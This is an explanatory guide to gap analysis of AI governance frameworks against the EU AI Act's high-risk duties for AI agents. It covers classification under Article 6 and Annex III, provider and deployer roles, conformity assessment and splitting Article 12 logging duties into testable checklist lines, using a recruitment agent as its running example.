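# Gap analysis of AI governance frameworks against the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI agents

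## What the Act requires, what an AI agent is and what a gap analysis does

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, places strict duties on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, and leaves most other systems with few duties or none. A gap analysis compares what a firm does to govern its AI with what the law requires, and lists what is missing.

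Suppose an outside auditor has checked a staffing company's policies, roles and reviews for AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and the company now holds a certificate for its AI management system. The company then starts using an AI agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews in managers' calendars and emails rejections to the rest. The certificate is not enough to show that the agent meets the Act's high-risk requirements, because the auditor looked at how the company manages AI in general, while most of those requirements apply to a particular system. They cover matters such as how the system's maker tested it, what it records and whether a recruiter can stop it before the rejections go out. Part of the work behind the certificate will still count, and the company needs to find out which part.

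### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by planning and by acting through other software, with little human involvement between steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance paper for companies that build agents, lists five functions that set agents apart, and the staffing company's agent has all of them. It plans by breaking the goal of filling a vacancy into sub-tasks and ordering them. It makes tool calls, which are single requests to other software, such as reading a file or sending an email. It carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. It changes things outside itself, sometimes irreversibly, as when it sends a rejection email. It also adjusts to results, so if a manager's calendar is full, it tries another week. Nannini and colleagues consider tool calls the critical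 difference between an agent and a language model on its own, which only returns text. Agents vary in how often they ask for approval. Some ask before every action, and others run from start to finish alone.

The Act has no separate legal category for agents, but they normally meet its broader definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as decisions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent is designed to act with autonomy, infers its next step from what it has just read, and influences other software directly through tool calls. Adaptation is optional, so an agent that never learns from use is still an AI system. The inference requirement excludes ordinary automation. For example,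 a script that sends a fixed acknowledgement whenever a form arrives acts without approval, but it is not an AI system because it only follows rules that a programmer wrote.

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site for the Act, says that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and constitute an AI system. It says it cannot be more precise while people use the word "agent" for different kinds of artefact. Nannini and colleagues can leave out "typically" because they first define an agent by its functions. On either view, the existing rules for AI systems apply to agents. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary", so for now a firm has to work from the Act's general text.

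The word "agentic" occurs once in the amended articles and annexes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act last summer, added Annex XIV, with codes for the kinds of AI that outside assessment bodies may apply to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The annex does not define the term, and the code creates no duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

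The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so being an agent neither makes a system high-risk nor exempts it. Several general provisions already address traits that agents have. Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the system's level of autonomy. Article 15 requires resilience against errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also covers interaction with other AI systems.

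### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use it is meant for. High-risk systems face the strictest rules the Act applies to AI it permits. The product category broadly covers AI that serves as a safety component of goods under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. For uses, Annex III lists sensitive areas, including education, credit and employment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the staffing company should expect its agent to qualify. There are exceptions, and the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

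The use route depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its authority in the course of its work. If the staffing company bought its agent, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company's own engineers built the agent and put it into service in-house under the company's name, the company is both. A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system in certain ways.

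Besides these two firms, a third usually supplies the model the agent runs on. Developers build most agents on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which the Act regulates separately from systems. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects. The model company is responsible for the model under Chapter V of the Act, and the vendor is responsible for the agent under Chapter III. The vendor cannot meet its own duties by showing that the model company has complied with the model rules.

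### The high-risk duties

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording of the requirements article by article. The table summarizes each main duty in one line.

| Article | Subject | Who | Duty in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Provider | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
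| 10 | Data | Provider | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and check them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Provider | Before launch, write the file that shows how the system meets the requirements, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Provider | Supply clear instructions, including the system's limits and known risks |
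| 14 | Human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Provider | Reach suitable accuracy, cope with errors and resist attacks |
| 17 | Quality management | Provider | Run a written system of procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incidents |
| 26 | Use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs |
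| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers | Before first use, assess the effects on people's rights (mainly public bodies, public services, credit scoring and some insurance) |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | Provider | Before launch, demonstrate that the system meets the requirements |
| 72 | Post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and review data on how the system performs in use, under a written plan |
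| 73 | Serious incidents | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Articles 9 to 15 concern the system itself. Article 17 concerns the provider's organisation, and Articles 26 and 27 concern the organisation that uses the system. A certified management system overlaps most with the organisational duties. It helps much less with questions about the system, such as whether a particular agent with particular tools halts safely when someone presses stop.

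The duties vary somewhat with circumstances. Under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so a recruitment agent and a surgical robot need not reach the same accuracy by the same means. Under Article 17, a small provider may run a simpler quality management system than a large one, but must be equally rigorous where compliance depends on it. The Commission must also produce a simplified technical documentation form for small and medium-sized firms and for "small mid-caps", the next size up.

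### Showing that a system conforms

In a conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone markets or uses it. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this alone. Article 43(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of that annex, which include employment (point 4). Under the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

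A recruitment agent can launch without outside review. Compliance rests on the provider's own evidence, which an authority can later ask to see, and the provider must keep the documentation available for ten years. Other systems face more scrutiny. Biometric systems may need assessment by an outside "notified body", depending on which standards the provider has applied, and AI in regulated products goes through the procedure in the relevant product law. The German technical association VDE notes that a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. A substantial modification is a change made after the system is placed on the market that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

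A provider can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard requested by the Commission and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a system built to such a standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), so the provider does not have to argue this from the text of the Act alone. Using the standards is voluntary, but Article 17 requires a provider that does not use them to document what it does instead. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so the staffing company's certificate does not create a presumption of conformity.

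### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed AI in machinery almost entirely from these rules, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law.

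The European Union explains in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons, that standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements all came late, which made compliance costlier than legislators had expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The duties will apply from the new dates even if the remaining standards are late again.

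The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6 to 27. Articles 43, 72 and 73 fall outside those sections, so under the literal wording of Article 113 they have applied since 2 August 2026. In practice they have little effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and Article 6, which defines that class, does not yet apply. It is sensible to plan for every line in the table together. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to issue guidance and a template for the post-market monitoring plan, so this help may come late in the planning.

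Other parts of the Act already bind a firm that uses agents:

- Since 2 February 2025 the Act has prohibited certain practices, among them harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission singles these out as particularly relevant to agents. New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.
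- Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment softened this duty, which no longer extends to guaranteeing any individual's level of knowledge.
- Companies that offer general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025.
- Since 2 August 2026 the transparency rules of Article 50 have applied, including the duty to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system. An agent that chats with candidates falls under it.

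The high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date (Article 111(2), reproduced from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). According to Recital 39 of the amending Regulation, this test applies to each type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date may keep selling identical units without extra obligations.

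That exemption suits agents badly because, unlike a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory, they tend to change within months as providers swap the underlying model, add tools and rewrite instructions. A vendor who plans to rely on Article 111(2) for a recruitment agent must avoid any significant change to the agent's design after 2 December 2027, and a deployer should ask whether the vendor intends to do so.

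Article 111(2) also requires providers and deployers of systems for public authorities to comply "in any case" by 2 August 2030. The sentence's wording and position suggest that it only ends the exemption for older systems that public authorities use, although the law firm Cooley presents it as a general extension for the public sector. On the narrower reading, a new recruitment agent that a ministry starts using in 2028 gets no extra time.

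### Fines

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so their maximum rises above EUR 15 million once turnover passes EUR 500 million. A group with EUR 2 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to EUR 60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms and, since the 2026 amendment, to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with EUR 100 million in turnover therefore faces at most EUR 3 million. Separate maximums apply to giving authorities misleading information (EUR 7.5 million or 1%) and to prohibited practices (EUR 35 million or 7%).

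The authority that would impose the fine depends on who built the agent. National authorities supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over the provider when the same company or corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the system on top of it, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some public and financial uses. The AI Office would supervise a model developer's recruitment agent, but not a similar agent from a software vendor that licenses the model. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a provider refuses, for example, to submit to an inspection.

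### What a gap analysis takes in and produces

The Act does not require a gap analysis, but there is a practical reason to do one early. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the postponement left the underlying obligations unchanged, and that risk management, documentation and governance structures take considerable time to build. Early December 2026 is about a year before the Annex III date.

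A gap analysis starts with a description of how the agent actually runs. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider's foundational task is an exhaustive inventory of the external actions the agent can take, the data that flow through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The analyst then adds the duties that apply to the firm in its role and the evidence the firm already holds, such as contracts, test results, logs and training records. This includes evidence from the firm's governance framework, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and controls it uses to manage its AI.

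A gap analysis produces a gap register, a table with one line per requirement that lists the evidence found, what is missing, an owner and a date. For the staffing company, the line on human oversight might record that company policy requires human review of every rejection and that the vendor's instructions describe a stop control. It would also record that nobody has tried the control while the agent was sending emails, and that the head of recruitment will test this by 1 March. The documents alone would suggest that the company met the requirement, so the gap appears only when someone asks for evidence from this agent.

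A conformity assessment draws on much of the same material as a gap analysis, but it is compulsory and is the provider's responsibility. The system may not go on the market unless the assessment concludes that it meets the requirements. A gap analysis has no legal effect and normally produces a list of failures. It can also have a wider scope, since a deployer can use one to check its own duties under Article 26, which no conformity assessment covers. For a provider under internal control, a gap analysis is a rehearsal for the conformity assessment, because the same people will later have to sign the declaration based on the same files.

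An audit differs from a gap analysis mainly in who does it. An independent auditor examines the evidence against fixed criteria and reports whether the firm met them, as the ISO/IEC 42001 auditor did. A gap analysis also covers controls that do not exist yet, and the firm's own staff often carry it out. The firm usually expects whoever finds a gap to help close it, but an auditor who designed a missing control could not credibly judge it afterwards.

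## Deciding which agents are high-risk and what role the firm has

Before a firm can fill in a gap register, it needs to inventory its agents, then determine which ones the Act treats as high-risk and whether it is the provider or the deployer of each.

### The agent inventory

The inventory has one entry per agent. The table shows how the staffing company might fill in the entry for its recruitment agent.

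| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| External actions | Ranks applications, books interviews, emails rejections | Shows what the agent can do to people |
| Data | CVs, application forms, managers' calendars | Shows whether the agent evaluates people from personal data |
| Connected systems | Applicant database, calendar, email | Shows where to look for logs and permissions |
| Affected people | Applicants, hiring managers | Shows whose rights are at stake |
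| Owner | Head of recruitment | Gives the analyst someone to ask and, later, someone to close gaps |
| Underlying model | Name, version and supplier | Shows who holds the model's documentation |

Nannini and colleagues put the inventory before any analysis of the agent's architecture because the rules that apply depend on the domain the agent works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The architecture is little help in determining these rules, since the vast majority of agents share one design, a language model that makes tool calls. A technical diagram of the recruitment agent would look much like one of an agent that tidies an inbox, but only the recruitment agent can keep an applicant from getting a job.

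The entry for external actions should cover everything the agent's accounts permit, not only what its makers expect it to do. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may use a permission nobody expected it to use.

Nannini and colleagues also suggest sorting actions into four levels: domain, process, type of decision and individual action. For the staffing company, these might be recruitment, screening, rejecting an applicant, and emailing a rejection to one person. Each level inherits the legal labels of the level above it. If the vendor later lets the agent send rejections by text message, that action falls under "rejecting an applicant" and inherits its high-risk label. They propose the scheme mainly for controlling running agents, but it also keeps an inventory consistent when one agent serves several departments.

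### Finding agents that nobody registered

A list compiled from purchasing records will miss agents, because employees can build them in ordinary office software without a budget or an IT project, and vendors add agent features to products the firm already uses.

Agents act through accounts and permissions on other software, which leaves traces. The IT department can list the applications that employees have authorised to read their mail, calendars or files, and the access keys that outside programs use to reach the applicant database or the payment system. Each key should have a known owner and purpose. If activity logs show one employee's account sending 300 emails at three in the morning, a program is probably sending them. Developers can search the firm's code for calls to language models, and the finance department can search invoices and expense claims for payments to model companies.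 For software the firm already licenses, someone has to read the release notes and check which agent features are switched on.

None of this will detect an employee who copies CVs into a personal account at home. The firm has to ask employees about such use, starting with teams whose work appears in Annex III, such as recruitment or lending. "Does any software send, book or change things without you clicking?" is a better question than "Do you use AI agents?", because people understand the word "agent" differently. Employees are more likely to answer honestly if the firm promises not to punish them for what they report.

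### The draft classification guidelines

The analyst then checks each agent against Article 6, starting with the product route, then the Annex III uses, and then the exceptions. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed help. They were due on 2 February, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

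The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were still a draft in early September 2026, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Anyone classifying an agent now should first check for a final text and note in the file which version they used.

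Even the Commission's final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A firm may therefore depart from them, but it should write down its reasons, because Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from the Commission's reading.

### The product route

An agent is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is either a product covered by the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product's conformity.

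The 2026 amendment narrowed both conditions. The definition of a safety component now excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation, service efficiency or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second condition.

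Medical agents are the most likely to qualify. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data falls under this route if its intended purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device. They also classify healthcare agents as high-risk "by definition" in their table of agent types. That is too broad, because the category includes scheduling, and an agent that only books appointments is unlikely to be a medical device.

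### The Annex III route

Most business agents that are high-risk will be so under Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
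- justice and democratic processes

An agent working in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a use on that area's closed list. For recruitment, the European Commission counts ranking, filtering and scoring candidates, and searching social media for people to approach. It leaves out software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording or answers new employees' questions about company policy. The agent need not make the hiring decision itself, as long as it appreciably influences the decision, for example by drawing up the shortlist.

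The exact wording of each use determines which agents it covers. The credit use covers only the assessment of natural persons, so an agent that examines a company's balance sheet for a business loan falls outside it. Several uses by public authorities also cover firms that act on an authority's behalf, such as a contractor whose agent checks benefit claims for a ministry. But an accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its own legal duties is not acting for the police, so its system does not fall under law enforcement.

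Some high-risk uses are easy to overlook. Point 4(b) of the annex covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, which the Commission takes to include punctuality, response times and performance ratings. An IT support agent that assigns fault reports to engineers according to who is on shift probably falls outside the annex, but one that gives the interesting work to engineers with the best ratings probably falls inside it, even though nobody in the firm thinks of it as a personnel system.

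### The same technology in different classes

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories, including coding, sales and IT operations. Four of them show how much the legal result can differ between agents with the same basic design.

| Category | Typical actions | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections | High-risk under Annex III, point 4(a) |
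| Finance | Processes invoices, triggers payments, reconciles accounts | High-risk only if it assesses people's creditworthiness (point 5(b)) |
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if it feeds credit or certain insurance decisions |
| Personal assistant | Drafts replies, books travel, summarizes documents | Normally transparency duties only |

The agent's degree of autonomy is not part of this test, so asking permission before every step does not by itself take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk category. Autonomy can matter for the underlying model. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission, in its answer on agents, says autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. That designation adds duties for the model company but does not make a travel-booking agent built on the model high-risk.

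According to the European Commission, having a person approve each decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class, as firms sometimes assume, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. One of its examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, which is high-risk even though they are free to override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Human oversight is also one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so providing it does not exempt a system from that class.

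### What the provider says the agent is for

Intended purpose is easy to establish for a product sold for recruitment, but harder for a general office agent that can sort CVs as readily as it can summarize meetings.

To determine an agent's intended purpose, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes about it. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, so a disclaimer alone is not enough. For example, a provider cannot exclude hiring in its terms of service and then show the agent sorting job applications in its advertisements.

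This does not make a vendor answerable for everything a customer might try, because reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). If a vendor excludes hiring wherever it describes its agent, the agent should not count as high-risk just because the vendor knows that some customer will eventually use it to screen CVs. The risk is greater for a vendor that keeps its description vague to sell to everyone. Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general agent platforms either to restrict high-risk uses through both contracts and technical controls, or to build for the strictest risk class they can foresee.

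A vendor's label doesn't determine whether an agent is high-risk, though deployers commonly classify by it. An agent that screens CVs falls under point 4(a) even if the vendor calls it a "copilot" or a "productivity assistant", or ticks "limited risk" on a procurement form. The analyst should read the manual and the sales pages and compare them with the inventory entry.

### The exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

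An agent that falls under Annex III may still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3), which lists four conditions. Meeting one is enough, with no separate assessment of how risky the system is. The conditions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and the European Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

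| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Booking interviews by mutual availability | Marking applications as more or less useful |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymized hiring decisions for bias | Proposing new assessments of candidates from past patterns |
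| Preparatory task | Converting CVs to a common format | Recommending a particular candidate |

Small differences in design can change whether an agent is high-risk. The Commission exempts a scheduler that uses only calendars, candidates' availability and practical limits such as time zones. But Nannini and colleagues place an agent that routes interview scheduling "based on applicant attributes" under point 4(a). If such an agent gives promising candidates the early slots, its scheduling starts to affect selection.

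The exceptions never apply to an Annex III system that profiles people. Under the definition the Act takes from EU data protection law, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or interests. Predicting from a CV how well someone will do the job is therefore profiling, while sorting people by age or height is not necessarily. The draft does not give a reason for the rule, but the rule fits the logic of the exceptions, since they cover supporting tasks and a profile is already a judgement about a person.

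The rule also covers profiling of people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy, which could qualify for the exception as detecting patterns. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews. This counts as profiling, so the exception does not apply.

The provider decides whether an exception applies and must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. The Commission expects the provider to state the system's intended purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, the condition for the exception it relies on, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register. If a vendor claims an exception,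 a deployer can therefore ask to see the system's database entry. Authorities may re-examine the claim and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### Agents made of several parts

The staffing company may not be able to classify each of its agent's functions separately and apply the high-risk duties only to the ranking, even though the scheduling function would qualify for an exception on its own.

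In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system when together they materially influence a decision about an individual, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into pieces. An exemption for one module does not apply if the combined system serves a high-risk use. The Commission applies the same rule to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Wilson Sonsini gives the example of agents that supply data to a separate decision-making system.

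A later paragraph of the draft excludes from the exceptions any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read alone, it would remove the exception even for a harmless scheduler that runs inside an agent. The narrower reading, in which the condition still applies, is more plausible because the paragraph refers back to the general principle, though with the wrong paragraph number. The final text may settle this.

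Separable parts can still qualify. Suppose the staffing company buys a scheduler from another vendor, and a recruiter gives it the names of the people to interview. The scheduler receives no scores and sends nothing back to the ranking agent, so there is a good case for treating it as a separate system. But if the ranking agent itself calls the scheduler whenever a candidate scores above 80, the two are linked actions in one selection process. The firm can check which arrangement it has in the inventory's list of connected systems.

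### How a deployer becomes a provider

After classifying the agent, the analyst records the firm's role. A firm that builds its own agent on a licensed model rarely also becomes the model's provider. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which Nannini and colleagues summarize, it does so only if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

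Article 25(1) can turn a deployer into the provider in three ways.

*Rebranding.* The staffing company offers the vendor's recruitment agent to its clients under its own brand. Because it has put its name on a high-risk system already on the market, it takes on the provider's duties, although the two firms may divide the obligations differently by contract.

The company keeps the vendor's name on the agent but retrains the ranking function on its own past hires. This is a substantial modification if the vendor's conformity assessment did not foresee the change and it affects compliance. In that case, the company becomes the provider of the modified agent.

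Suppose a company licenses a general office agent whose vendor consistently excludes hiring from its permitted uses. The company's recruitment team then sets the agent up to shortlist applicants. This repurposing makes the agent high-risk and makes the company responsible for it as provider.

In each case the company takes on all the provider duties, and the original vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor must help the new provider by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

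Repurposing can therefore leave a firm worse off than the other two routes. The staffing company would have to document and test an agent it did not design, and the vendor would owe it no help under that paragraph. In most cases the company would do better to stop using the office agent for shortlisting and buy a product intended for recruitment.

It is less clear how much use it takes to change an agent's intended purpose. A standing set of instructions for ranking applicants looks like a change. One recruiter asking the office agent about a single CV is a harder case. The draft guidelines only restate the three triggers, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until those appear, a cautious firm would forbid such use and also check for it when searching for unregistered agents, because staff may ignore the ban.

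### When to classify again

An agent's classification depends on facts that can change, so it is a mistake to classify it only at purchase, as many firms will. For example, an interview scheduler that was exempt in January may receive an update in June that suggests whom to interview first. The exception no longer applies because the scheduler now ranks candidates, even though the product has the same name and the firm has signed nothing new.

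The Act provides for an annual review of the Annex III list. The European Commission may add or remove uses, or add conditions to the exceptions, without a full legislative procedure.

A firm should reassess an agent's classification whenever the agent gains a tool or a data source, another department starts using it, the vendor rewrites its sales materials, or the Commission adopts its final guidelines. It should also reassess every agent on a fixed date each year to catch changes that nobody reported. Each inventory entry should record the class, the Annex III point or exception relied on, the firm's role and the date of the decision. It should also include a copy of the vendor's description from that date, because the intended purpose depends on that wording and vendors can edit their websites at any time.

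## Turning the Act into a checklist and grading the evidence

Once the analyst knows which agents are high-risk and what role the firm has, they need to divide the Act's requirements into lines in the gap register that can each be tested. A single paragraph of the Act can contain many duties. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten separate norms in Article 10(2) on data governance. If the register has only one line for that paragraph, the analyst has to give a single yes or no for all ten.

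Firms often have no method for this step. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports interviews with ten people and a survey of 15 who work in areas such as software requirements, data science and compliance. Many had no structured way to apply the Act's duties in projects or trace them to evidence. The sample is small, but the finding explains why so many registers start as a list of article titles.

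### Splitting an article into lines

A testable line has four parts:

- the duty-holder, who must act
- the object, which is what must exist or happen
- the condition, which determines when the duty applies and how far it goes
- the proof, which is the evidence that would satisfy a sceptical reader

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) devised rules for splitting a legal text so that different people can split it the same way. They start from the smallest numbered unit, such as Article 9(5)(a), and give each point in a list the subject and verb of the sentence that introduces it. If a unit contains separate blocks of text, or more than one "shall" or "must", they split it again. They then discard statements that impose nothing on a firm, such as permissions with "may", tasks for the Commission and sentences that only introduce a list.

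These rules are a good start, but they follow the grammar of the law, and each line also has to work as a test. It helps to split a line again whenever one half could pass while the other fails. Long lines are also hard to read. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked five experts to rate 37 requirements that an AI tool had written. Only two fell short on clarity, and these had the longest descriptions, at about 300 and 350 words.

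### Article 12(2), line by line

Article 12 concerns logs, the records that software automatically makes of its own activity. Paragraph 2, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives it, requires that "logging capabilities shall enable the recording of events relevant for" three purposes:

- (a) identifying situations that may result in the system presenting a risk or in a substantial modification
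- (b) facilitating the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72
- (c) monitoring the system's operation under Article 26(5), which is the deployer's task

The mechanical rules give this paragraph three checklist lines, because it has one "shall" and three points, but it is easier to test as four. Point (a) joins two purposes with "or", and a log can serve one without the other. For example, a log might record every ranking and email but not the vendor's replacement of the underlying model.

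The grammatical subject of the sentence is "logging capabilities", so the analyst has to find the duty-holder in Article 16(a), which requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the requirements. The paragraph's opening words add a condition to all four lines that traceability must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose. For the recruitment agent, the result might look like this.

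| Line | Duty-holder | Object | Condition | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(2)(a), risk | Provider | Logging of events that help identify a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | High-risk system; detail suited to recruitment | In a test, the agent wrongly rejects a group of invented applicants, and the log shows the rankings and the emails it sent |
| 12(2)(a), modification | Provider | Logging of events that help identify a substantial modification | As above; concerns changes after launch that the first conformity assessment did not foresee | After a trial change of model, the log shows both versions, the time and who approved the change |
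| 12(2)(b) | Provider | Logging that supports post-market monitoring | As above; depends on the monitoring plan | An analyst calculates every measure in the plan for one week from the logs |
| 12(2)(c) | Provider | Logging that lets the deployer monitor operation | As above; depends on the instructions for use | A member of the deployer's staff finds a faulty run in the log without the vendor's help |

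The analyst has to write the proof column, because the Act prescribes no minimum log content for recruitment systems. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the Act's only such minimum, in Article 12(3), applies to remote biometric identification. The Commission's request for a harmonised standard on logging doesn't help either, since it only refers back to Article 12. The European standards bodies' draft standard, prEN 18229-1, may eventually fill the gap.

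Until then, an analyst can borrow ideas from *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank's compliance and development teams to split Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 checklist items with 488 guiding questions. Article 12(2)(a) has 22 questions, including what numerical threshold makes an event count as a risk and trigger a log entry, and who started and approved a modification. The questions are prompts for finding evidence, so a firm doesn't need a separate checklist line for each. They are also written for a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training, so a firm that retrains its model must add lines on training data.

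Researchers disagree about how much an agent's log must contain. Mahale reads the three purposes as concerning the system as a whole, so a provider could serve them and still be unable to identify which tool call decided a contested case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on workflows that people and AI share, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough and should also show who owned the final decision. The wording supports logging whatever the stated purposes require for the particular agent. The recruitment agent can harm someone by sending an email, so its log needs to include tool calls, but the paragraph does not require an explanation of each call.

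### What kinds of requirement the Act contains

Schnitzer and colleagues applied their splitting rules to Articles 8 to 15 and obtained 111 candidate requirements. They kept 87, all from Articles 9 to 15. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted these into three categories. Risk-related requirements directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased data. Process requirements call for a procedure or an organisational capability, and documentation requirements call for a particular document or piece of information.

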